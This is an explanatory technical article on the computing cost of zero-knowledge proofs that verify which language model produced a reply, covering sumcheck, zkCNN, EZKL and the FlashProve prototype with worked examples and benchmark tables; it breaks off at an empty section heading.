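# The Cost of Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models

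## What is proved, and how the cost is counted

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML, applies the method to AI models. The statement is typically "this reply came from this particular model", and the secret is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The main obstacle is the computing time that proving takes. Proving has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI's account of a meeting it co-hosted that May. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that needs 70 to 95 times the computing time of an ordinary run, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s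 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

### Why a negotiator would want a proof

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI agents bargain over one item on behalf of their owners. The seller's agent has a private cost, the buyer's agent has a private value, and they take turns proposing a price, accepting or walking away. If the cost is 60 and the value is 100, for example, any price in between leaves both sides better off. But the seller's agent does not know the buyer's limit, and if it holds out for 110 in the hope that the buyer will pay that much, the sale fails.

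A higher demand brings in more if the other side accepts it, but makes refusal more likely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, because of this trade-off, no mechanism can guarantee that a buyer and seller with private valuations will trade whenever they should. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this result to AI agents and notes that the failure comes from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable models will not remove it by default.

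Why doesn't the buyer simply state its limit? Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked the same question about states. Two states that would both lose by fighting could gain by sharing what they know of their own strength and resolve, but each also gains by exaggerating. In Fearon's model, state B makes a free announcement before state A makes a demand. If A's demand depended on the announcement, B would always announce whatever produced the smallest demand, true or not. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and, unless it picks its demands at random, makes the same demand whatever B announces. A can learn more from costly signals, such as mobilizing troops, because a less resolved state might not send them.

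A zero-knowledge proof is credible because a liar cannot feasibly produce a valid one. Unlike a costly signal, it does not depend on expense for its credibility, so making it cheaper to produce does not weaken it. The owner of a negotiating agent could use one to show that the agent turns down a certain offer when given a certain prompt. Handing over the weights would also show this, but the other side could then run the model in private and search for the worst offer it accepts. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats this as a general problem of disclosure, because nobody can credibly promise not to exploit what they have seen.

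All of this depends on how much a proof costs and how long it takes. A proof that takes an hour doesn't help agents that exchange offers every few seconds, and nobody will pay more for a proof than the deal is worth.

Uses other than bargaining drive most of the engineering. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the ordinary customer, who cannot tell whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the reply. This customer needs the same proof as the parties to a bargain.

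### The parties and the guarantees

The prover holds the weights and makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) writes the input as *x*, the weights as *θ*, and the model's output as *y* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*). Both parties know *x*, *y* and the architecture *f*, meaning the sequence of operations. Only the prover knows *θ*, which cryptographers call the witness.

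Proving the equation alone would show almost nothing, since a prover can always find some weights that turn *x* into *y*. So the prover first publishes a commitment *C*, a short fingerprint computed from the weights and some random data *r*. The commitment is binding (the prover cannot later find other weights that fit it) and hiding (nobody can recover the weights from it). The prover then proves that it knows *θ* and *r* such that *C* = Com(*θ*, *r*) and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) = *y*.

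A useful proof has three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover succeeds. Soundness means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability. Katz's lecture slides, *ZK Proofs*, bound this probability by 2<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is a security setting, so it is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup> when λ = 100. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The usual test is whether someone without the weights could have produced messages that look the same to the verifier.

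"Proof" is a slightly loose term here. The computer scientist Justin Thaler distinguishes proofs from arguments. In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist, but finding one would take an enormous amount of computing power. Most practical systems, including FlashProve, are zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge arguments that are short, quick to check and sent as a single message.

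### The life of one proof

1. The prover computes the commitment and publishes it. This happens once per model, and again if the owner changes the weights.
2. The verifier supplies an input. The prover runs the model on it and keeps the intermediate results of each layer.
3. The prover expresses the run as equations over a finite field, the integers modulo a prime, and makes a proof that the intermediate results satisfy them all. Many systems do this with sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about one random point. In a live exchange the verifier would pick the random points. To avoid the back-and-forth, the prover derives them from a hash of its own messages so far, which it cannot steer.
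4. The prover sends the output and the proof.
5. The verifier runs a checking program on the commitment, the input, the output and the proof, and accepts or rejects. It needs no access to the weights.

An accepted proof shows that this output came from the committed weights on this input, but not that the output is true or that the model is safe or any good. The commitment does not identify the model either, so someone the verifier trusts, such as an outside evaluator, must have tested a model under the same commitment.

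In a negotiation, a proof about one prompt does not show what the agent will do on the next, so an owner who wants to show a general policy needs many proofs, or a proof with every move. The proof also covers only the weights, so it does not show that the prompt is true. In the experiment described in *Who Should Know What?*, the agent receives the seller's cost as a line of text. An owner could write a false cost there, and the proof would still be valid. Zero knowledge covers the proof but not the agent's replies, so a rival can still learn about the model by collecting enough of them.

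### What a language model computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through dozens of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying the vectors by large matrices of weights. In the attention step, the model compares each token's vector with those of the tokens before it, turns the comparison scores into proportions, and mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. After the last layer, the model gives a score to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one.

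The model applies nonlinear functions between the matrix multiplications. Softmax turns scores into proportions by the formula e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>. Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size, and activation functions change individual values nonlinearly so that successive layers do not reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

Matrix multiplication consists of additions and multiplications, which a finite field handles directly once quantization has replaced the model's floating-point numbers with integers. Multiplying an *a* × *n* matrix of inputs by an *n* × *b* matrix of weights takes *abn* multiplications, but *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives a method whose number of equations grows only as *an* + *nb*. For 1,000 tokens and a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix, the model performs 25 billion multiplications,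 while the proof needs on the order of 30 million equations. Proving is still slower than running the model, because each equation takes the prover far more work than a multiplication takes the model. Exponentials and square roots can't be expressed as directly in a finite field. Provers usually handle them with lookup arguments, which show that every value in a list appears in an agreed table, and these functions can take up a much larger share of the proving work than of the model's own computation.

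Some models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many blocks of weights for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on which Anthropic tested FlashProve, has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

A model can process a prompt in one forward pass because it already has all the tokens. It generates a reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token reply takes roughly 500 passes. Once the reply is complete, the prover can recompute the scores behind every generated token in a single pass over the prompt and reply together, because each position depends only on earlier ones.

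### The quantities to track

ZKProof (2018), an initiative to standardize these proofs, asks anyone who claims efficiency to report all the performance figures relevant to the intended use and to compare like with like. For language models, there are eight such figures. The right-hand column gives FlashProve's values on a single Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU, from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The prover time and minimum latency are calculated from the throughput by division.

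| Quantity | What it counts | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment time | Fingerprinting the weights, once per model | about 39 minutes |
| Prover time | Computing time spent on one proof | about 9 GPU-seconds per 1,024 tokens |
| Prover memory | Memory the prover's machine must have | 80 GB on the GPU, about 290 GB on the host |
| Proof size | Data sent with each reply | about 19 MB per 1,024 tokens |
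| Verification time | Checking one proof | about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |
| Throughput | Tokens proved per second, across all requests | about 110 |
| Latency | The wait for one particular proof | at least 9 seconds |
| Overhead | Computing time for the proof divided by that for the run | about 72 or 94, depending on the load |

The commitment takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, or about 0.15 milliseconds per request. An owner who retrains an agent before every negotiation has to repeat the 39-minute commitment each time.

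FlashProve's verifier takes 17 seconds, longer than the request's share of the prover's time. Extra processor threads barely help, since verification takes 21 seconds on a single thread. Peng and colleagues note that verification usually takes far fewer resources than proving, and this is true of FlashProve's hardware requirements because its verifier needs no GPU.

### Throughput, latency and the choice of baseline

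Throughput can improve while latency gets worse, because provers work on several requests at once. A hypothetical prover might need 60 seconds of fixed work per batch, for instance to move the weights through the GPU, plus 2 seconds for each 1,000-token request.

| | One request | Batch of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the batch | 62 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Throughput | 16 tokens per second | 250 tokens per second |
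| GPU time per request | 62 seconds | 4 seconds |

Batching cuts the computation per proof about fifteenfold but nearly doubles the wait. The wait is longer still if the requests arrive at different times. With one request every 10 seconds, the first waits 290 seconds for the batch to fill and another 120 for the proof, a total of nearly seven minutes. A company auditing yesterday's traffic would choose the batch, but two agents in the middle of a negotiation might accept the extra computation of a single proof to get it sooner.

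Overhead depends just as much on the baseline, the inference time by which proving time is divided. Suppose the same GPU takes 2 seconds to answer one request alone, but can answer 100 together in 10 seconds, or 0.1 seconds each. With the same prover and model, the batched proof, at 4 seconds, then has an overhead of 2 relative to the first baseline and 40 relative to the second, while the single proof has an overhead of 31 or 620.

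FlashProve's two overhead figures differ for this reason. Pogorelec gives the baseline as the same model running in an 8-bit number format on eight H100s with the serving software vLLM. The overhead was about 72 across runs and about 94 at the heaviest load, where the GPUs serve the most tokens per second. Multiplying those ratios by 110 tokens per second gives a baseline of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* reports over 1,000 tokens per second for each user with the same model on eight newer GPUs. For a single user, that is about 125 per GPU, which would put FlashProve's overhead near 1. That comparison would be worthless as a measure of cost, because a machine tuned to answer one user as fast as possible leaves most of its capacity idle.

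## The first measured costs, on image classifiers and small networks, 2021 to 2023

Researchers first measured realistic proving times on image classifiers. A common test was VGG16, a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small grids of weights across a picture to pick out edges, textures and eventually objects. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports that Groth16, a general-purpose zkSNARK from 2016, would have needed more than a decade to prove one run of VGG16. Peng and colleagues report that a 2020 system called vCNN cut this to about eight hours by proving each convolution as one multiplication of two polynomials instead of many separate products. A year later, zkCNN, which relied on sumcheck, took a minute and a half.

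### Proving a matrix product with sumcheck

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, because each of the *n*² entries in the product is a sum of *n* products. Checking that *AB* = *C* takes only about 3*n*² multiplications if one picks a random vector *v* and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. A wrong *C* almost always fails this check. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1979, according to ARPA Network's *Demonstrating the Accuracy of an AI Model through Zero-Knowledge Proof* (2025). But whoever runs the check needs every entry of *A* and *B*, and in a neural network one of those matrices holds the secret weights.

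Sumcheck offers a similar saving without giving the verifier the matrices. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised it around 1990, and Thaler adapted it to matrix multiplication in 2013.

Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Sumcheck first turns each matrix into a polynomial. With rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial *a*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives the entry of *A* in row *x* and column *y*, so *a*(1, 0) = 3. Similarly, *b*(*y*, *z*) = 5 + 2*y* + *z* gives the entries of *B*, and *c*(*x*, *z*) = 19 + 24*x* + 3*z* + 4*xz* gives those of *C*.

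The polynomials also have values at points other than 0 and 1, where every entry of the matrix can affect the result. Two different matrices give polynomials that disagree at nearly all of these points, so comparing them at one random point is a good test of whether the matrices are equal. The statement *AB* = *C* becomes

*c*(*x*, *z*) = *a*(*x*, 0)·*b*(0, *z*) + *a*(*x*, 1)·*b*(1, *z*).

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime. With 1,009 as the prime, no number in this example is large enough to wrap around.

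1. The prover states *C*. The verifier picks random values, say *x* = 2 and *z* = 3, and computes *c*(2, 3) = 100. The prover now has to show that the right-hand side also equals 100 at this point.
2. The prover multiplies the two polynomials with *y* left open and sends the result, *g*(*y*) = *a*(2, *y*)·*b*(*y*, 3) = (5 + *y*)(8 + 2*y*) = 40 + 18*y* + 2*y*². The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
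3. The verifier doesn't yet know that *g* is the right polynomial. It picks another random value, say *y* = 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144.
4. The prover states that *a*(2, 4) = 9 and *b*(4, 3) = 16. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

The verifier has now replaced a claim about whole matrices with a claim about one value of *a* and one value of *b*. If *B* holds the weights, the prover uses the commitment to show that *b*(4, 3) is 16.

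Suppose instead that the prover lies and gives the top-left entry of *C* as 20. Then *c*(2, 3) is 102. The true *g* adds up to 100, so the prover must send a different polynomial, perhaps 41 + 18*y* + 2*y*². At *y* = 4 this gives 145, but the true product is 144, so the check fails. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the lie goes undetected at a random *y* with a probability of at most 2 in 1,009. The first random point has a similar chance of hiding the wrong entry. Real systems use far larger primes. The zkCNN code, which its developers published as TAMUCrypto, uses an elliptic curve whose field has more than 10<sup>76</sup> elements.

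With larger matrices, the position *y* needs several binary digits, and each digit gets its own variable and round. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in that round's variable, with the earlier variables fixed at the verifier's random values and the later ones summed over 0 and 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the value carried over from the previous round.

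### What the saving amounts to

Sumcheck saves work on large matrices, though not on 2 × 2 ones. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but each matrix has only about 17 million entries. The prover goes through *A* once and *B* once to fix *x* and *z*, which reduces each matrix to a list of 4,096 numbers. The lists halve in length with each of the 12 rounds, so the rounds add only tens of thousands of multiplications. Including a pass over *C*, the prover does about 50 million multiplications, more than a thousand times fewer than the matrix product requires.

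The messages are short too. *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) gives their length as 3*ℓ* + 2 field elements for *ℓ* rounds. For 12 rounds that is 38 elements, or about 1.2 kB at 32 bytes each.

The prover still has to do the 69 billion multiplications to run the model, in addition to the work of the proof. Multiplying two 255-bit field elements also takes much longer than multiplying two 8-bit integers. But even if it took a hundred times as long, the sumcheck would take less than a tenth as long as the matrix product.

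This saving depends on many inputs sharing the same weights. The example is equivalent to passing a text of 4,096 tokens through one weight matrix. A single token needs only 17 million multiplications, and the prover has to go through all 17 million weights to prove that they were done correctly, so the saving disappears. This is a good reason to prove a whole reply in one pass instead of token by token.

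The prover works backwards through the network's layers. The sumcheck for the last layer leaves one claim about that layer's weights and one about its input, which is the output of the layer before. The next sumcheck starts from the claim about the input. At the end, the verifier has a claim about the network's input, which it can check itself.

*SafetyNets* (2017) applied this method to neural networks four years before zkCNN, but in a simpler setting. The verifier owned the model and only needed to check that a cloud server had run it correctly, so the weights did not have to stay secret. The method also required activation functions that squared their input, because squaring is an ordinary field operation.

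### The costs that remain

Most image classifiers use the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A computer does this with one comparison. A finite field doesn't usefully distinguish negative numbers from positive ones, since −1 is the same element as the prime minus 1. The prover therefore splits each number into binary digits, proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits together represent the number, and uses them to determine the sign.

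On a 32 × 32 image, VGG16 performs about 313 million multiplications and applies ReLU about 276,000 times. ReLU is a negligible part of the computation when the network runs without a proof. But if each number passed to ReLU has 25 bits, the proof has to cover about 7 million bits, nearly half the number of weights in the network. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still attributed the high cost of proving AI models to their nonlinear operations.

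Commitments also take up much of the prover's time. The prover commits to the weights once, but the binary digits change with every input, so it must commit to them again for each proof. In zkCNN, a commitment requires elliptic-curve operations, which take far longer than the field multiplications in sumcheck. General-purpose systems spend even more time on commitments because they typically commit to the result of every multiplication as well. Balbás and colleagues give this as a reason for the speed of sumcheck-based provers, which do most of their work using only field operations.

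Keeping the weights secret also adds some work. Thaler pointed out in a post for ZKProof (2020) that sumcheck is not zero-knowledge by itself. In the 2 × 2 example, the verifier learned that 5 + 2·4 + 3 = 16, which is an equation in the entries of *B*. Enough of these equations would let the verifier solve for the weights. Zero-knowledge versions add random terms to the prover's messages to hide these values.

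Sumcheck's share of the total cost has grown as engineers have cut the other costs. In *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving*, Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) describe sumcheck as a bottleneck in newer proof systems, especially those that prove the execution of ordinary computer programs.

### zkCNN

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) extended sumcheck to convolutions. In a convolution, the network slides a small grid of weights across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. This amounts to multiplying two polynomials. A common method uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT) to convert each polynomial's coefficients into its values at *N* special points, multiplies the values pair by pair, and transforms the results back into coefficients.

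The Fourier transform is itself a matrix product. Its matrix has *N*² entries of the form ω<sup>*xy*</sup>, where ω is a fixed number whose *N*th power is 1. Going through all of them would cancel the benefit. But if *y* has the binary digits *y*<sub>0</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub> and so on, then

ω<sup>*xy*</sup> = ∏<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *y*<sub>*i*</sub> + *y*<sub>*i*</sub>·ω<sup>2<sup>*i*</sup>*x*</sup>).

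The powers in this formula repeat. The first factor has *N* different powers, the next has *N*/2, then *N*/4, so the prover can compute what it needs in a number of steps proportional to *N*. The standard FFT algorithm takes about *N* log *N* steps, so for large *N*, proving the transform takes fewer steps than computing it.

Liu and colleagues also reduced the prover's work in several other ways. A layer of VGG16 can have 512 input channels, each a separate grid of numbers. Because the transform is linear, the prover can add the channels together first and prove one inverse transform instead of 512. The prover can also combine ReLU with max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block, typically 2 × 2. Applying ReLU and then max pooling gives the same result as taking the largest of the four numbers and 0, so the prover can handle both functions together and split each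 number into binary digits only once.

The results improved between Liu and colleagues' first preprint in May 2021 and the version they published that November.

| VGG16, 15 million parameters | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Prover time | 163 seconds | 88.3 seconds |
| Proof size | 230 kB | 341 kB |
| Verification time | 172 milliseconds | 59.3 milliseconds |
| Stated speedup over earlier systems | 1,000 times | 1,264 times |
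| Images in the accuracy proof | 100 | 20 |

The proof grew by about half while both times fell. It was much longer than the 192-byte proofs of ZEN, an earlier system from 2021, but ZEN took 147 to 4,710 seconds on much smaller networks.

The 1,264-fold speedup is less reliable than the timings. A note to the video accompanying *zkCNN* describes it as an estimate relative to vCNN, and it implies that vCNN would have needed 31 hours. Peng and colleagues list eight hours for vCNN, which would make the speedup about 330-fold. The video note also gives a 213-fold speedup over ZEN on LeNet-5, a small classifier.

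Dividing proving time by the time of an ordinary run gives the overhead, which is a more useful figure. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved VGG16 in 12.6 seconds and reported an overhead of 10 over an ordinary CPU run. That implies the ordinary run took about 1.26 seconds, which would give zkCNN an overhead of about 70. But 1.26 seconds is slow for 313 million multiplications. Well-tuned software on a modern processor needs less than a tenth of a second, and against that baseline zkCNN's overhead would be about 900 or more.

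The network was also small, since this version of VGG16 takes 32 × 32-pixel images, while the standard version takes larger photographs and has about 138 million parameters. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) estimated that zkCNN would need at least 1,597 seconds for a MobileNet, a compact classifier for full-size photographs. That is 18 times as long as for VGG16, although MobileNets have fewer parameters, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to proving time.

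Balbás and colleagues found two inefficiencies in the Fourier method. It needs separate proofs for the transform, the multiplication and the inverse transform, and it pads the grid of weights to the size of the image, so 9 weights can take up 1,024 entries. They wrote convolutions as matrix products instead, which made proving up to five times faster and proofs up to ten times shorter.

Liu and colleagues also proved the secret network's accuracy on 20 public images. This is closer to what a negotiator or an auditor wants, because it gives evidence of the model's quality and not just of where one answer came from. But 20 images are very few, and a network that gets 18 of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Proving all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of this size, would take about ten days at 88.3 seconds each, though a joint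 proof could share some of the work. The released code does not allow a direct test of this, because it accepts only one picture and duplicates it to fill a batch. It also lacks the complete zero-knowledge property.

In 2021, a system called Mystique handled a larger network, ResNet-101, a classifier with 42.5 million parameters. Peng and colleagues list a time of 262 seconds on a machine with 32 GB of memory. The verifier has to take part while the prover makes the proof, and nobody else can rely on the result. Two negotiating parties might accept these limits, but the proof also requires sending 0.99 GB of data, which takes about 80 seconds on a 100-megabit connection.

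### The Cost of Intelligence

*The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compares six proof systems on the same small networks. Five were general-purpose (Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2 and Plonky2), and the sixth was zkCNN. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which alternate matrix multiplications with nonlinear functions. Cao and colleagues made them progressively larger and deeper and recorded how proving time and memory grew. They published the paper in January 2023 and added it to a cryptography archive in May 2026.

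Earlier comparisons had mostly set one group's timings against another's, and the differences in machines and networks made the results uncertain. Testing provers on a common set of networks removes much of that uncertainty. It also tests memory use, which is a stricter limit than speed because a prover that runs out of memory produces no proof.

All six authors worked at Modulus Labs, a startup that had raised $1.3 million to make AI accountable with zero-knowledge proofs, according to Fortune (2023). Their paper ends by arguing for a custom prover. The company therefore had a commercial reason to stress the shortcomings of existing tools, which is a reason for caution about the paper's best-known figure, an overhead of about 1,000 times.

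The paper's 1000x figure does not match its own timings. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, the paper gives 0.008 seconds for an ordinary run of a small network and 0.6 seconds for a proof with zkCNN's method, and describes the difference as "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup". The ratio of those timings is 75. If one of them were wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio could be 750, which would fit the description. But when noze checked the paper's cost equations, both times differed from the published ones by a factor of ten, and the ratio was again 75.

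The better-supported overhead for zkCNN is therefore 75, for one small network whose dimensions the paper doesn't state. An overhead of 1,000 better fits general-purpose systems, which Qu and colleagues say typically exceed it. If the run covered a single input, the figure of 75 also excludes any saving from sharing weights across many inputs.

The 2023 prover's overhead of 75 would have been far higher against a baseline as efficient as FlashProve's, so FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 is an improvement.

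### What people concluded about language models

These results made proofs for large language models look impractical, mainly because people extrapolated from general-purpose systems. *ZKTorch* (2025) states that such a system could take hundreds of hours to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. noze reports that even in August 2026, when the startup Attestable announced a prover for language models, it wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible". The company was promoting its product, but the measurements of 2021 to 2023 had given people reason for that view.

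Scaling zkCNN's result by parameter count gives a lower estimate of about 11 hours for Llama-2-7B, which has about 470 times as many parameters as the small VGG16 that zkCNN proved in 88.3 seconds. This estimate is rough, since VGG16 uses each weight about 20 times per image while a language model uses each weight once per token. Still, it suggests that matrix multiplication was not what made language models impractical to prove.

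The harder problem was that zkCNN could not prove a language model. It split numbers into binary digits, which works well for ReLU and max pooling because they only compare numbers, but softmax and normalization would take many more equations per value. General-purpose tools based on halo2 could express these functions but used a lot of memory. In 2024, researchers found a more efficient method that used lookup arguments designed for large arrays of numbers.

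## General-purpose tools and their memory limits, 2022 to 2024

zkCNN was fast because its designers built it around one kind of network. From 2022, other developers tried the opposite approach and wrote compilers that translate almost any model into a circuit, a set of equations that all hold only if the prover did the computation correctly. An existing proof system then handles the circuit. The company Zkonduit started one such compiler, EZKL, in August 2022. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), in *ZKML*, presented another that could handle a small language model. Both produce circuits for halo2, a general-purpose zkSNARK from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash.

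### The circuit as a grid

A halo2 circuit is a grid whose cells hold elements of a finite field defined by a 254-bit prime. The number of rows must be a power of two. The prover fills the grid with the input, the weights and the intermediate results, and these values must satisfy three kinds of constraints.

- A polynomial constraint requires an expression in the cells of a row to equal zero. For example, *q*·(*a*·*b* − *c*) = 0 forces *c* to be the product of *a* and *b*. The selector *q* is 1 in rows where the constraint applies and 0 elsewhere.
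- A copy constraint requires two cells to be equal, which carries the result of one step into the next.
- A lookup constraint requires certain cells in a row to match a row of a fixed table.

Suppose a neuron multiplies the inputs 3 and 5 by the weights 2 and −4, adds the products and applies ReLU. In EZKL's layout, each multiplication gets a row with an input, a weight and a running total.

| Row | Cells | Constraints |
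|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | Polynomial: 3 × 2 + 0 = 6 |
| 2 | 5, −4, −14 | Polynomial: 5 × (−4) + 6 = −14 |
| 3 | −14, 0 | Copy: −14 is the total from row 2. Lookup: (−14, 0) is in the ReLU table |

EZKL's *Honey I SNARKED the GPT* explains that when a column is full, the compiler continues the calculation at the top of a new set of columns. EZKL reads models in ONNX, a common file format with more than 100 operations. An existing library reduces these to about 20, so EZKL's developers had to write constraints only for those.

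ZKML proves softmax, which zkCNN could not prove efficiently, in several steps, because a single table for the whole function would be too large. With 10 inputs and 256 possible values for each, the table would need 256<sup>10</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>24</sup>. The prover first finds the largest score and subtracts it from every score, which leaves the result unchanged but keeps the exponentials in a narrow range. It then looks up each exponential, adds them up and divides each one by the total.

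Each step needs only a few constraints. To prove that *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*, the prover shows that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0 and that *c* − *a* and *c* − *b* both appear in a table of non-negative numbers. To prove that *c* is *b*/*a* rounded down, it shows that *b* = *ca* + *r* for a remainder *r* smaller than *a*.

### Binary digits or a table

There is usually more than one way to write an operation, and the most efficient one depends on the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU. If the input has *b* bits, the prover can split it into binary digits, as zkCNN does, which takes *b* + 2 cells. Using a lookup table takes only two cells, one for the input and one for the output, but the table must list every possible input, so it has at least 2<sup>*b*</sup> rows.

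At 16 bits, the digits take 18 cells per ReLU. The table takes 2 cells per ReLU plus 131,072 for its two columns, so it takes fewer cells in total once ReLU is applied more than 8,192 times. The small VGG16 from 2021 applies ReLU about 276,000 times.

| Cells needed | Binary digits | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU, 16 bits | 18 | 131,074 |
| 276,000 ReLUs, 16 bits | 5.0 million | 0.7 million |
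| 276,000 ReLUs, 25 bits | 7.5 million | 67.7 million |

The table takes a seventh of the resources that the digits do at 16 bits but nine times as much at 25, because each extra bit doubles its length. ReLU can use the digits instead, but exponentials have no comparably efficient alternative, so the longest table that fits in the grid limits their precision. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), which describes a later prover, names this as a weakness of EZKL. Multiplication makes the problem worse because the product of two fixed-point numbers has as many fractional digits as both together. EZKL therefore has to scale numbers down periodically to keep them within the table's range, which takes more lookups.

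Counting cells is still too simple, because a new column adds a cell to every row of the grid. Chen and colleagues consider a grid with 10 columns and 2<sup>20</sup> rows (about a million), all but 100 of them in use. They compare three ways to add 16-bit ReLUs.

| Method | New columns | Rows for one ReLU | Rows for 262,144 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 3 | 1 | 0.26 million |
| New constraint for binary digits | 1 | 4 | 1.0 million |
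| Existing arithmetic constraints | 0 | 32 | 8.4 million |

For a single ReLU, the existing constraints use the fewest resources even though they take the most rows, because those 32 rows were already empty and each new column adds a million cells. For 262,144 ReLUs, the table is likely to use fewer resources.

### What EZKL costs

EZKL's developers tested it on two very small transformers based on nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of the GPT design. They used a server with a 24-core AMD processor and 512 GB of memory.

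| | 4 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 250,000 | 1 million |
| Constraints | 16 million | 64 million |
| Key generation, once per circuit | 1,232 seconds | 3,043 seconds |
| Prover time | 1,828 seconds | 5,169 seconds |

The larger model took 86 minutes to prove, although it has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The larger and smaller models both have about 64 constraints per parameter. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication per token, and each multiplication takes roughly one constraint, so this would fit an input of about 64 tokens.

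EZKL's developers chose RISC Zero and Orion for comparison in *Benchmarking ZKML Frameworks*. EZKL was on average 66 times as fast as RISC Zero and used 98% less memory; it was 2.9 times as fast as Orion and used 64% less. RISC Zero proves the execution of an ordinary program, one processor instruction after another, and Orion also runs on a virtual machine. EZKL translates the model directly into a circuit, which avoids proving each of those instructions.

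The size of the advantage is uncertain. The test covered only four simple kinds of model, such as linear regression, and no neural networks. BrainBench, a comparison site built on the same test suite, lists much larger gaps. For a support vector machine, a simple classifier, EZKL took 0.12 seconds and used 15 MB of memory, Orion took 0.76 seconds and used 55 MB, and RISC Zero took nearly three minutes and used 4.9 GB. According to the site, the comparison is not like for like because EZKL runs directly on the hardware.

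Akor, Ahakonye and colleagues measured memory more closely in *Benchmarking CNN Components in EZKL*. They ran EZKL 23.0.3 on single layers and small CNNs for 32 × 32 images, using a workstation with a 14-core Intel processor, 125 GB of memory and three graphics cards. Single layers took 2 to 261 seconds to prove.

| Small CNN | Constraints | Prover time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the image within its convolutions | 1.1 million | 70 seconds | 11 GB |
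| Average pooling, ReLU in one layer | 5.3 million | 291 seconds | 58 GB |
| Average pooling, no ReLU | 5.5 million | 289 seconds | 59 GB |
| Max pooling, ReLU throughout | not measured | out of memory | over 125 GB |

A diagram in the paper gives proof sizes of 150 to 250 kB, but the detailed results range from 75 kB to 39 MB for single layers and are about 479 kB for each complete network. Ten of the 36 experiments ran out of memory, all while generating the proving key. These included a single convolution layer on a 32 × 32 image, even though complete networks with convolutions needed less than 60 GB.

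Akor and colleagues conclude that system memory is the bottleneck, and the failed runs support this. They also observed that the graphics cards were less than 5% busy, but this may be partly due to how they installed the software, because EZKL's GPU acceleration is a separate option.

EZKL remains in use, and in November 2026 *ZKCache* (2026) still listed it among the widely used tools for zkML. The tool still relies on halo2, according to its code page, Zkonduit's *EZKL*. The newest version on PyPI (2026), the main repository for Python software, is 23.0.5, from February 2026. The security firm Trail of Bits put 11 weeks of work into a code review dated March 2025, which covered an earlier version, 21.0.0 (*Zkonduit EZKL*, 2025).

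### ZKML and the choice of layout

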